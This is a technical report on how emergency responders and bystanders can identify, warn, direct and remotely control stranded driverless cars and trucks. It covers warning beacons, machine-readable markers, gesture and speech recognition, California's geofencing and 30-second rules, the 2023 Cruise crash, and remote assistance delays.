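A broken-down truck is harder to avoid than a car, and American rules have long required its driver to put out warning devices. A driverless truck has nobody to place them. A human driver must set out three reflective triangles or equivalent flares within ten minutes of stopping on a highway or its shoulder. On an ordinary two-way road, one goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, and the other two go about 100 feet away, one in each direction.

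Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, to accept flashing amber beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes the two studies they submitted. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a closed track, half by day and half by night. The participants preferred the beacons to triangles as a sign that a truck had stopped. Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas interstate and used its sensors to record more than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the study. Similar proportions of drivers responded to the beacons and the triangles, and at similar distances.

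The Texas study is the stronger evidence because it measured what unsuspecting drivers did. But it covered a truck on the right shoulder of one stretch of road, and neither report describes the weather. Critics asked what would happen behind a blind corner, after an electrical failure or when the truck lay on its side. FMCSA refused the request in December 2024, writing that the application lacked detail about the devices and that the limited data did not support an exemption for the whole industry.

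The agency later allowed the beacons under temporary waivers with firmer conditions. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) specifies forward- and rear-facing amber lights, at least 100 inches above the ground, that flash at a different rate from the hazard lights. The amber lights need redundant power sources so that a single fault can't switch them all off, and they must flash until the truck moves again or somebody recovers it.

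Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the company reported that 34 trucks had driven over 500,000 miles in three months under the first waiver. No beacon had failed, and no truck had been in a collision while its beacons were flashing. But the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total, or about 18 minutes per truck. That is enough to show that the lights usually switch on, but far too little to measure how often other drivers hit a truck that relies on them.

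FMCSA granted the exemption anyway. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that it took effect on 7 October 2026, runs until 7 October 2031 and is open to other companies with level 4 trucks that notify the agency. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) lists the main conditions. The beacons must start within five minutes, compared with ten under the waiver, and the hazard lights must stay on. Companies must report crashes within five days and file annual reports. Trucks with human drivers still need triangles.

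A van driver had challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court, which declined on 5 October to suspend them. That same day, the driver asked the court to reconsider.

Truckers' main objection concerns distance. One trucker quoted in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) argued that triangles matter because they stand well behind the truck. On a straight road the advantage is small, since an approaching truck at 65 miles per hour covers 100 feet in about one second and its driver could see a high flashing light from much further away. But near a bend or the top of a hill, the rule requires the stopped truck's driver to place a triangle up to 500 feet back, towards the obstruction. At 500 feet, the triangle gives approaching drivers about five seconds' notice of a truck they cannot yet see, which a light on the cab cannot do.

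A fleet owner also pointed out, in a comment reproduced by CDLLife, that triangles need no electricity. In response to the objections, FMCSA said that triangles can fall over too, and that drivers may place them wrongly or be too badly hurt to place them. The agency has no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles, but it has little data on beacons of any kind. The crash reports of the next five years will therefore be a better test than the studies.

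A beacon adds little for a helper on foot. It makes the truck easy to notice, but tow trucks and road crews also use flashing amber lights, and the beacon doesn't show whether the truck might drive off.

### Printed labels, QR codes and screens

Printed text is the simplest way to identify a vehicle, and the only common one that needs no power. A company name, a vehicle number and an emergency phone number let a bystander tell the operator which car is in the way. American guidance for road signs assumes that people can read letters from 30 feet away for every inch of height, so digits 10 centimetres tall should be legible from about 36 metres. A helper needs light to read them. Dirt, snow or crash damage can also make them unreadable, so the same number should appear on several sides of the vehicle.

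A QR code holds more than a short label but works only close up. Phones can generally read one from up to about ten times its width away, so a code 20 centimetres wide works from two metres, which is close enough for the car to hit the person scanning it if it moves. Many codes contain only a web address, so the phone needs a connection to open the page. Since 2013, Mercedes-Benz has put codes on its cars that lead rescuers to a sheet showing where they can safely cut the body. This works in a crash where reception is good, but where there is no signal or the network is overloaded, the code itself has to contain the important facts as text.

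Screens can show live status in plain words. Waymo's cars already have a small roof display that shows a waiting passenger's initials, and similar hardware could show "Stuck. Call this number." A normal screen goes dark when the power fails. If the computer freezes but the power stays on, the screen may keep showing an old message, which is worse. A clock on the display, or the time of the last update, would let a helper notice this.

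### Short-range radio and the example of drones

A radio signal can reach someone who is still at a safe distance, even in darkness or smoke. Under Part 89 of the US aviation rules, known as Remote ID, most drones must already broadcast a serial number or temporary session number, their position, height and speed, the location of the control station, the time and an emergency status. They must send this at least once a second on frequencies that ordinary phones can receive. The Federal Aviation Administration first proposed that drones also report over the internet, but dropped this from the final rule in 2021. Because the broadcast does not need an internet connection, a police officer with a suitable app can identify a drone where there is no mobile coverage.

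Drones with built-in Remote ID must broadcast their emergency status. Older drones can instead use an add-on module, which is required to broadcast identity and position but not emergency status. ASTM F3411, the technical standard that manufacturers use, has status codes for a drone on the ground, in the air, in an emergency or with a failed Remote ID system. There is no code for what the emergency is, and the broadcast stops when the power fails.

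A driverless car could copy most of this design with a cheap Bluetooth transmitter. Its range would be tens of metres in a busy street and perhaps a few hundred in the open. The transmitter should have its own small battery and processor, so that it can signal that the main computer has failed. Unlike a lamp, a radio message will reach only people with the right app. In a row of five stopped robotaxis, the helper also has to match each message to a car, for instance by the vehicle number painted on the side.

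The European standard EN 302 637-3, which covers warnings that vehicles send directly to one another, already includes optional fields for a stationary vehicle. They cover how long it has been standing, the cause, any dangerous goods, the number of occupants, the vehicle's identity and how it stores energy. This is close to what a rescuer needs, but the fields do not indicate whether an automated driving system might move the vehicle or how to release it. Ordinary phones can't receive the signal, so responders would need a fire engine or patrol car with the right equipment.

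### How ships and mines do it

For generations, ships have had a signal to show that they cannot manoeuvre normally. The international collision regulations call a vessel "not under command" when an exceptional circumstance, such as an engine failure, prevents it from manoeuvring as the rules require. Under Rule 27, it shows two red lights, one above the other and visible all round, or two black balls by day. On a ship longer than 50 metres, the lights must be visible from at least three nautical miles. Other powered vessels must keep out of the way of a vessel that is not under command. Many ships also transmit this status through AIS, the radio system that broadcasts a ship's identity and position.

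Under Rule 27, the lights for a ship that is unable to manoeuvre are not distress signals, which the regulations list separately. Stranded robotaxis would benefit from the same distinction, because an empty car in a side street needs a tow truck, while one with a trapped passenger needs the fire department. The black balls are also a good precedent for cars because they still work when the ship has lost all power. But someone has to hoist them, so a driverless car would need a mechanism that drops into place by itself.

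A ship's crew decides when the ship is not under command, but a car's software cannot switch on a "stuck" light if it has not detected that the car is stuck. One remedy is a small separate circuit that turns the light on when the main computer stops sending a regular signal. This would catch a computer crash or freeze, but not a car that blocks an ambulance while its computer is working normally.

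Driverless haul trucks in mines carry coloured lamps that show whether they are in manual or autonomous mode. ISO 17757, the international safety standard for such machines, covers how they indicate their mode. The colours vary between manufacturers, but a mine controls who enters the area and can teach everyone its scheme. A city cannot train every pedestrian, so all makes of vehicle there have to use the same simple scheme.

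There is no standard marker to show that a driverless vehicle is stuck. J3134 covers only whether the driving system is on, and the European radio message reports a stationary vehicle without describing its automation. The UN's lighting group agreed in April to keep discussing "call for help signals", according to GRE's *Lighting and Light-signalling* (2026), but it has adopted none. A related draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would require a car to flash its indicators and sound an alarm when it detects a child left inside. That rule would at least establish that a parked car can alert strangers to a problem without involving its maker.

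### An example of a machine-readable record

Every vehicle could carry a common marker with a short record in the same format. The following design is an illustration and does not come from any standard.

| Field | Kind | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the format | Fixed | 1 |
| Company code | Fixed | 2 |
| Vehicle number | Fixed | 4 |
| Emergency phone number, two digits per byte | Fixed | 8 |
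| Energy source and built-in dangers | Fixed | 1 |
| Type and location of the release control | Fixed | 1 |
| Driving system off, holding still, able to move or failed | Live | 1 |
| Reason for the stop | Live | 1 |
| Number of people inside | Live | 1 |
| Current dangers, such as fire or battery damage | Live | 1 |
| Minutes since last contact with the company | Live | 1 |
| Time of the record | Live | 4 |

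The fixed fields take up 17 bytes and the live ones 9, for a total of 26. The record is this short because it uses codes, so a helper's app must have downloaded a list before the emergency to turn company code 212 into a name. Every live field also needs a code for "unknown", since a car with a broken cabin camera should not report that it is empty.

Anyone could broadcast a false record, so the company may want to add a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that an app can check offline. Common modern signatures are 64 bytes long, and identifying the key takes 4 more bytes, which brings the record to 94 bytes. If the app doesn't already have the company's public key, the record must include it in a certificate signed by an authority that the app trusts. A minimal certificate contains the 32-byte key, a 2-byte company code, a 4-byte expiry date and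 the authority's 64-byte signature. These 102 bytes bring the total to 196.

A standard Bluetooth broadcast holds 31 bytes. Labels for the data take up 4, leaving 27 for the record. If the record has to be split, each packet also needs a byte for its number. The QR sizes below assume medium error correction, which lets a phone read a code with about 15% of its data damaged.

| Record | Bytes | QR code | Standard Bluetooth broadcast |
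|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields only | 17 | 25 × 25 squares | Fits |
| All fields | 26 | 25 × 25 squares | Fits, with 1 byte to spare |
| All fields, signed | 94 | 41 × 41 squares | Needs 4 packets |
| All fields, signed, with certificate | 196 | 57 × 57 squares | Needs 8 packets |

All four versions fit easily into a QR code, but the signature makes the record too large for an ordinary Bluetooth broadcast packet. The car could send the unsigned record constantly and the signature in further packets, so a firefighter would see the basic facts at once and the proof a second or two later. Bluetooth 5 also has an extended broadcast that can carry all 196 bytes in one packet, although some phones can't receive it. A signature doesn't prevent somebody from copying a genuine label onto another machine, which is part of the question of who may take control.

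### What survives a dead battery

The table compares the carriers when the vehicle loses all power, including any backup battery. The ranges are rough and assume clear weather.

| Carrier | Useful range | What it can show | After all power is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard lights | Hundreds of metres | That there is some hazard | Nothing |
| Turquoise lamp | 100 metres or more | That the driving system is on | Nothing, which looks like "off" |
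| Truck beacons | Hundreds of metres | That a truck has stopped | Nothing |
| Printed number | Tens of metres | Fixed identity | Unchanged |
| Printed QR code | About 2 metres | All the fixed fields | Unchanged |
| Ordinary screen | Several metres | Fixed and live fields | Nothing |
| Electronic paper | Several metres | Fixed and live fields | The last image |
| Bluetooth broadcast | Tens of metres or more | Fixed and live fields | Nothing |
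| Contactless (NFC) tag | A few centimetres | Fixed and live fields | The last data written |

Electronic paper, the kind of display used in e-readers, needs power only to change its image. A contactless tag like the one in a bank card draws its power from the phone that reads it, and some types can be updated by the car's computer while the car is running. Either could preserve the last known status of a car that has lost power, such as "two people inside at 17:42". The passengers may have left since then, so a rescuer still has to look through the window. A message that the driving system is off needs even more caution, because a car that looks dead may only have lost its display.

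## Warning or directing the machine from outside

Lamps, labels and radio markers pass information from the machine to people, but people may also need to pass information to the machine. A firefighter may see that a power line has fallen across the road ahead, or a passer-by may see that a stopped car is blocking an ambulance. Giving the machine this information is different from taking control of it, because the automated driving system still decides what to do and does the driving.

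### Signals and messages

People at the scene can give a signal that the car must detect with its own sensors, such as a raised hand, a shout, a siren, a flare or a row of cones. They can also send it data, directly by short-range radio or through the company's servers.

A car that has lost its network connection can still respond to a signal, but its software has to interpret it. A message can specify an exact area and time and works in darkness and smoke, but it reaches only cars with a working receiver.

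A car with several microphones can estimate a siren's direction from differences in the sound's arrival time. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so for microphones 1.5 metres apart the difference is at most 1.5 ÷ 343 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds. The car can infer from the siren that an emergency vehicle is coming, but not which lane it needs. Cones are easy to detect with cameras or lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, but it is harder to infer that five cones in a slanting line close the lane. A flare gives lidar very little to measure, so the car depends on its cameras. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator complained that cars were ignoring flares and cones, but the complaint does not establish whether the cars failed to detect these objects or failed to interpret them correctly.

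### How a car reads a gesture

To follow a hand signal, a car has to detect the person, judge whether they have authority over traffic, interpret the movement and choose an action.

Detection usually starts with software that locates joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each video frame, turning the person into a moving stick figure. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) applied this method to CTPGesture, a video collection of Chinese traffic police signals. The software found a body in 99.6% of about 134,000 frames, but an officer half hidden behind a fire engine would be harder to find.

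Gesture experiments generally don't test whether software can tell who has the authority to direct a car, because the researchers know in advance whether their videos show police officers or pedestrians. On the street, a car would have to rely on clues such as a uniform, a reflective vest or flashing lights nearby. Tandon and colleagues propose that the software produce separate confidence scores for the gesture and for the person's authority to give it. A car could then obey "stop" from anybody but accept "go" at a red light only from someone clearly directing traffic. However, this would let any prankster or protester hold the car in place.

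Researchers have measured interpretation more than any other stage. Li and colleagues built a system that classifies the last two seconds of video as one of eight police commands or "no gesture". It was right 93.3% of the time, whereas a system that always answered "no gesture" would have scored 57%.

The system classified 8.5% of the "stop" samples as no command, so a car might keep driving towards an officer with a raised hand. But the system takes nearly four overlapping samples per second, and many of these errors occur while the officer's arm is still moving into position, so a car would often respond late rather than miss the signal entirely. In 98.8% of cases, the system produced the correct command within ten predictions, or about 2.7 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 22 metres in that time.

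The system also classified about 6% of the "no gesture" samples as commands. If these errors were spread evenly, the system would detect an order every four or five seconds from an officer who was just standing there. Withholding uncertain predictions reduces these false orders but also causes the system to miss some real ones.

Many emergencies happen at night, when performance is probably worse. When the team darkened three of the test videos, the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 81 out of 100, compared with 92 for the full set of unaltered videos. Part of the gap may come from the choice of videos.

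Training data is also scarce. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, found only one public dataset of police gestures. It consists of 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese police signals, some filmed indoors or on a pavement. Results from staged recordings like these probably overstate how well a system would work at a busy crash scene.

Bystanders don't use official police signals. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, sorted 180 outdoor clips of pedestrians into "stop", "go", "thank or greet" and "no gesture", with 87% accuracy when they combined body position and hand movement. Body position alone gave 83%, and hand movement alone gave 67%. The main difficulty was that a raised hand can mean either "stop" or "hello". A car that mistakes a warning for a greeting would drive on towards the hazard. The task was easier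 than it would be on a road, because each clip showed one person and the team had cut out the frames before and after the gesture.

General models that describe videos in words might cope better with improvised gestures, because they do not depend on a fixed list of movements. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested three such models, all able to run offline, on eight clips of one actor in front of a white wall. The models' F1 scores were between 0.14 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while licensed drivers scored 0.70. The models' scores are out of date because current models are much stronger, but the human score still suggests that some of these gestures are ambiguous even to experienced drivers. In two of the clips, the actor stops the car in front while waving other traffic through, so the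 viewer has to work out which hand is meant for whom.

Some robotaxis already respond to police gestures, according to a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD cited by Tandon and colleagues, who give no error rate for these cars.

Even after reading a gesture correctly, the car has to decide whether to comply. If an officer waves it forward, it has to check that no person or fire hose is in its path. When it is unsure, the usual safe choice is to do nothing. That works for a car approaching a junction, but it leaves a car that is already blocking an ambulance in the way.

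### Speaking to the car

Speech can express a request more precisely than a gesture. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for sending spoken requests to a car, demonstrated outdoors in Aveiro, Portugal. The pedestrian carries a small computer and wears a headset that displays messages. When they speak, software transcribes the words and matches them to one of five requests, such as "stop" or "slow down". If its confidence is at least 80%, the software sends the request to the car by short-range radio. The car checks whether the request is safe, and the headset displays the car's answer.

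Recognising a request took 0.37 seconds on a local computer and 0.44 seconds with a server. The local software got 7.0% of words wrong, or 8.0% with added street noise. The server's larger model got 2.9% wrong, or 3.4% with the noise. Without a network only the local version is available, and at an 8% error rate a two-word command such as "Car, stop" would contain an error about 15% of the time. Some of these errors would not change the meaning, but others would force the person to repeat the command. The tests used computer-generated speech, so accents, wind and panic could make the results worse.

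The headset puts the microphone close to the speaker's mouth, but a bystander would have to shout to microphones on the car. A shout of 85 decibels at one metre drops to about 65 at ten metres, which is quieter than many busy streets. The bystander would also have to make clear which vehicle they mean, since "Car, stop" could apply to every robotaxi in a row. Clérigo and colleagues tested only one person with one car.

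They also surveyed 124 people, mostly young and Portuguese, about which commands they would use. "Stop" was the clear favourite, while "Car, go around that" got the lowest rating. One participant pointed out that "go ahead" might be meant for a pedestrian who wants to cross, and a car that obeyed it could hit the pedestrian. Clérigo and colleagues suggest that the car should treat a command as more certain when speech and gesture agree, and should ask for clarification or do nothing when they conflict.

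Software that understands a command must also decide whether to obey it. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 202 scenarios for in-car voice assistants, such as a passenger asking to unlock the doors. Language models received the command, the speaker's role, the vehicle's state and a list of available functions. They chose one of seven responses, including carrying out the command, refusing it and asking for confirmation.

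The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose the expected response in 89.1% of scenarios. It and two other models that run on company servers each carried out two or three of the 161 commands that they should not have carried out immediately. The better of the two small local models chose the expected response in only 61.4% of scenarios and wrongly carried out 22 commands. A car without a connection would depend on a local model, although newer local models are probably better than these two.

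None of the speakers in the test was a police officer, and the models did not have to work out who was speaking, so the task would be harder on a street. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate program should check permissions and the vehicle's state before the vehicle acts. In a stranded car, this program could keep the car still whenever the sensors detect something in the way, regardless of the language model's output.

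### California's emergency geofencing message

Since 1 July 2026, a California law has let emergency officials direct a whole fleet at once by sending its company an emergency geofencing message, which tells driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. According to the text on FindLaw, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may send one. They can describe the area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable method, and must include an initial duration, which they can extend later.

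An agency has to arrange to send messages in advance. After an official gives notice that they want to start, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information. The law requires "commonly available communication methods" but doesn't set a common format, so a city with several robotaxi companies may have to learn several procedures.

The company must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message. Some press reports say instead that the cars must have left the area by then. *DMV updates AV rules to improve accountability* (Awan, 2026) can be read either way, because it describes companies directing their fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* supports the reading that the deadline applies only to issuing the direction. After commenters objected that the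 draft rules went beyond the law, the department changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the duty to issue direction.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Needs a link to the car |
|---|---|---|
| An official sends the area and duration to the company | None | No |
| The company issues direction to its fleet | Two minutes after receipt | No |
| The direction arrives in each car | None | Yes |
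| The car plans a route out of the area or around it | None | No |
| The car leaves or stays away | None | Only if it needs help on the way |

The difference between the two readings matters because a car travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in two minutes. If the company takes that long to send the direction, the car may already have reached the fire. Even once the direction is sent, the car may get stuck in traffic. Any company would find it hard to guarantee that its cars leave by a deadline, but the law also does not require it to tell the official which cars have left. Awan reports that cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter, and that violations can lead to restrictions on a company's permit. A company could therefore meet the two-minute deadline and still face permit restrictions if a car stays.

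Sending a message does not guarantee that a vehicle will keep out of the way. Before the law took effect, San Francisco sent two similar messages, but a Waymo car still blocked the fire unit in Chinatown during the blackout.

If a car has lost its connection, the direction reaches the company's servers but not the car. A car that has stopped inside the zone stays there, and one driving through a gap in mobile coverage may enter the zone because it has no information that the zone exists. The company can tell which cars have not acknowledged the direction. If it gave officials the last known positions of those cars, fire crews would know where they might meet one.

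### A warning that needs no network

A fire engine could broadcast the same warning directly to nearby cars. The European hazard message would be a suitable basis, since it can already describe a stationary vehicle. Clérigo and colleagues used this type of message to carry the pedestrian's requests. In their earlier work, a direct radio message from a vehicle took about 82 milliseconds to reach a pedestrian's display.

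A local version of the geofencing message would need:

- a transmitter at the scene with its own power supply, either on the emergency vehicle or in a portable unit that crews put down like a flare
- a receiver in every make of driverless car, using the same radio technology and message format
- a description of the area, the requested action and an expiry time, so that a forgotten transmitter doesn't keep a street closed
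- proof of the sender's authority that the car can verify offline
- an automated driving system that still works and has instructions for responding

With a range of 300 metres, a transmitter would warn a car approaching at 50 km/h about 22 seconds before the car reached it. That is enough time to stop or turn off, and the warning would reach nearby cars much sooner than one sent through a two-minute process. A car three kilometres away would not receive the broadcast and might choose a route through the closed street, so the broadcast would work best alongside the message to the company. Cars could also repeat the warning to others, which would extend its range but also spread any mistake or false warning further.

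The same radio could help cars from one fleet avoid blocking one another. If the disabled robotaxi near the Presidio had broadcast that it could not move, the cars waiting behind it could have looked for a way around, assuming its radio still had power.

Planned closures are easier to handle. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange publishes roadworks, lane closures and detours in a format that cars can read. Tandon and colleagues note that its coverage is limited because it depends on local agencies taking part. A car that downloaded this data before losing its connection could still use it, but the data would not include a fire that had just started.

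### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The crash that caused the most trouble for the robotaxi industry shows how little time an outsider may have to intervene. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped on top of her, where anyone looking from the side could have seen her legs. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities regulator.

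Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the timing from the investigators' reports:

| Seconds after the car hit the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
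| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, too short a time for any human to react. The remote staff, whom Fortune (2024) places in Scottsdale, Arizona, were also too late to prevent the second movement. One of them recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side", according to the software engineer Luu's notes on the investigation. Emergency responders began to arrive about four minutes after the crash. A geofencing procedure that takes two minutes would also have been too slow.

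A shout might have shortened the dragging under ideal conditions. Suppose a bystander saw the car start to move at 1.83 seconds, took 1.5 seconds to react and needed 0.7 seconds to shout "Car, stop". If the software recognised the command 0.4 seconds later and the car took one second to brake, it would have stopped after about 5.4 seconds, roughly three seconds earlier than it did but still more than three seconds after the dragging began. The car would also have had to pick out the shout from the street noise and act on a stranger's command immediately. A raised hand would have taken about as long, and the cameras would have had to see it in the dark.

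Koopman notes that the car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped. In that case, a shout could have helped more, by preventing most of the dragging. No bystander signal could have prevented the second movement altogether, because even someone who reacted to the collision itself would have needed more than 1.83 seconds to make the car respond.

The car's own left side camera also showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person trapped underneath. It had classified the crash as a side impact, for which pulling over seemed a reasonable response. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again.

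A compulsory pause after a collision would have given bystanders time to help. Within a minute, one of them could have told the remote staff that someone was under the car, or stood in front of it with both hands raised. The stopped car would have blocked a lane, but that is minor compared with the risk to someone under the wheels. On a fast road, however, staying in the lane exposes passengers to a second crash.

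Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November because their software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed put. The description that NHTSA quotes covers cases where pulling over "is not the desired post-collision response", so the software still has to decide which collisions call for pulling over. It misclassified the collision in San Francisco, and a pause that depends on the same classification could fail too. A car that always waits after hitting something, unless staying put is clearly more dangerous, would give a bystander a chance to correct the mistake.

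## Voice links and remote control

When a car stays put after a crash, people at the scene have time to correct it, but they often need help from the company's staff. A police officer beside a stuck robotaxi can reach the staff through an intercom on the car or by phone.

### A call from the roadside

After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car did not move while people in the street shouted at it to go. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a video of the scene and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. The officer got into the front seat about 30 seconds later, then took almost another minute to switch off the automated driving system with Waymo's help and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

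The operator first has to know which car the caller means. An intercom can send the car's identity along with the call, but an officer using a phone has to read out a vehicle number or licence plate. If several robotaxis have stopped in a row, one wrong digit could lead the operator to release the wrong car.

The operator then needs to see the scene, and companies differ in what they let their staff see. Waymo's assistants can check whether anyone is inside. Motional, another robotaxi company, wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that its agents can see only outside the car and cannot hear sound from the cabin. To find out whether anyone is inside, they would have to ask the officer to look through the window.

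Waymo sends calls from the police to its Event Response Team, its most experienced assistants, who also deal with collisions and arrange towing.

An intercom stops working if the car loses power or its connection. A bystander can still reach the company by phone, but the operator has no live picture and cannot send the car a command.

### California's 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, California has set the same time limit for both routes. According to the statute on FindLaw, a company must run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless vehicles are on public roads, and a remote operator must pick up within 30 seconds. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device through which an official nearby can reach an operator within 30 seconds of making a request. On either route, the operator must have "situational awareness" and be able to:

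- immobilize the vehicle,
- allow an emergency official to move it, or
- cause it to move as the official directs.

The California DMV also requires remote assistants to be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, with no automated functions running. This lets an officer ask the operator to hold a car still while people work around it.

The 30-second limit covers only the time until somebody answers. It addresses waits like the dispatcher's 53-minute call during the San Francisco blackout, but not how long the operator then takes to solve the problem. When companies apply for a driverless testing permit, they certify that they can meet the limit. Their monthly immobilization reports must include the length of each stop, but don't have to include how long anyone waited on the phone.

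Under the statute, commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more that do not carry passengers do not need the voice device, and their makers do not have to give police and firefighters access to an override. The phone line is still compulsory. The DMV's regulations repeat the 30-second limit for heavy trucks and add requirements for roadside inspections. The company must describe how the truck will get to the inspection site safely, and certify that both the driving system and the remote staff can follow an officer's directions.

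### Giving advice and driving remotely

Besides approving or suggesting manoeuvres, a remote assistant can identify an object the software does not recognise, according to Wolf and colleagues. The assistant can also let the car temporarily do something outside its operational design domain, such as crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle. Tesla's staff can nudge a car a short distance forward or backward, unlock its doors, change its destination and reboot its system.

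A remote driver needs much more equipment. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (de Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving station with a steering wheel, pedals and three curved 32-inch screens. Headphones carry sound from the car, and a moving platform under the seat reproduces its vibrations, because earlier research found that this improves a remote driver's awareness. The team tested the system on a closed track over a 5G network.

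Most of the data travels from the car to the operator. A compressed high-definition video stream typically takes 2 to 5 megabits per second, so three cameras need 6 to 15. Steering and braking commands of 100 bytes, sent 50 times a second, add only 0.04 megabits per second in the other direction. An assistant deciding whether a car can pass a parked van may manage with a few still pictures, which a weak connection can carry. A remote driver needs continuous video, which the car must upload, and mobile networks usually offer less capacity for uploads than for downloads.

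| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Approve a manoeuvre, suggest a path, identify an object | Steer, brake, accelerate |
| Picture | Video, or still images in simple cases | Continuous video from several cameras |
| Effect of a short delay | The answer arrives slightly later | The car moves on before it responds |
| Can free a car from | An obstacle, a confusing scene, a dark traffic signal | The same, and some failures of the driving system |
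| Cannot free a car from | A failed driving system, or a move that the software refuses | A lost link, or failed cameras, steering or brakes |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies in the Senate inquiry with remote drivers. According to its letter, an operator must first have tried everything else, the car must be stationary at the start, and the system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts any commands. The automated driving system also has to grant access. Tesla's remote drivers may therefore also be unable to control a car whose driving system has crashed completely, unless a reboot restores the system.

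### What the delay does

A remote driver sees a slightly old picture, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. At 10 miles per hour, Tesla's limit, a car covers 4.5 metres per second. If the signal takes 150 milliseconds each way, the car travels 1.3 metres during the two delays, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 250 milliseconds each way, it travels 2.2 metres during the delays. At 30 miles per hour, the distances would be 4 and 6.7 metres.

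The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The companies gave these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | Not published |
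| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Tesla and Aurora | Not published | Not published |

Delay matters most for Tesla, because its staff can drive the cars remotely, but the company gave no figure for it. For the other companies, a fraction of a second makes little difference when the car is stationary. Advice can still be dangerous if the scene changes before it arrives, for example if a cyclist moves into the car's path. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and all seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore unsafe advice.

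This safeguard failed at least once. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The manoeuvre was illegal, although nobody steered the car remotely.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes Waymo's distinction between assistance and driving, and accuses the company of using rhetorical devices to avoid the issue. Waymo points out that TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it follows the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit supports Waymo's claim that its staff don't steer, but the school bus case shows that a person can affect a car's safety without steering it. For an officer at the roadside, it matters more that a car which only takes advice may stay where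 it is when remote staff advise it to move.

### How many people are on duty

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 cars, but only its Event Response Team handles police officers' calls about stuck cars. That whole team is in the United States. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, roughly half of its assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. If each shift has the same split, at most about 35 people on duty can take such a call, or one for every 86 cars. The real number is probably lower, because the team is only part of the American staff.

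The delays of 150 and 250 milliseconds are medians, so half of all messages take longer. Waymo argues that physical distance matters less than the route through the network, and notes that its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds higher. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an assistant takes several seconds to study the scene and answer. The overseas staff also do not handle the most complex emergencies.

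Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers. A raw count would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people, which is one reason the company gives for not publishing it. But requests that the cars cannot resolve alone may all arrive at once, as they did in the December blackout. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the resulting traffic jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

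Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a way to manage a surge in requests for remote help. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Taking cars out of service early reduces requests before a queue builds up, but cars already stuck in traffic still need help.

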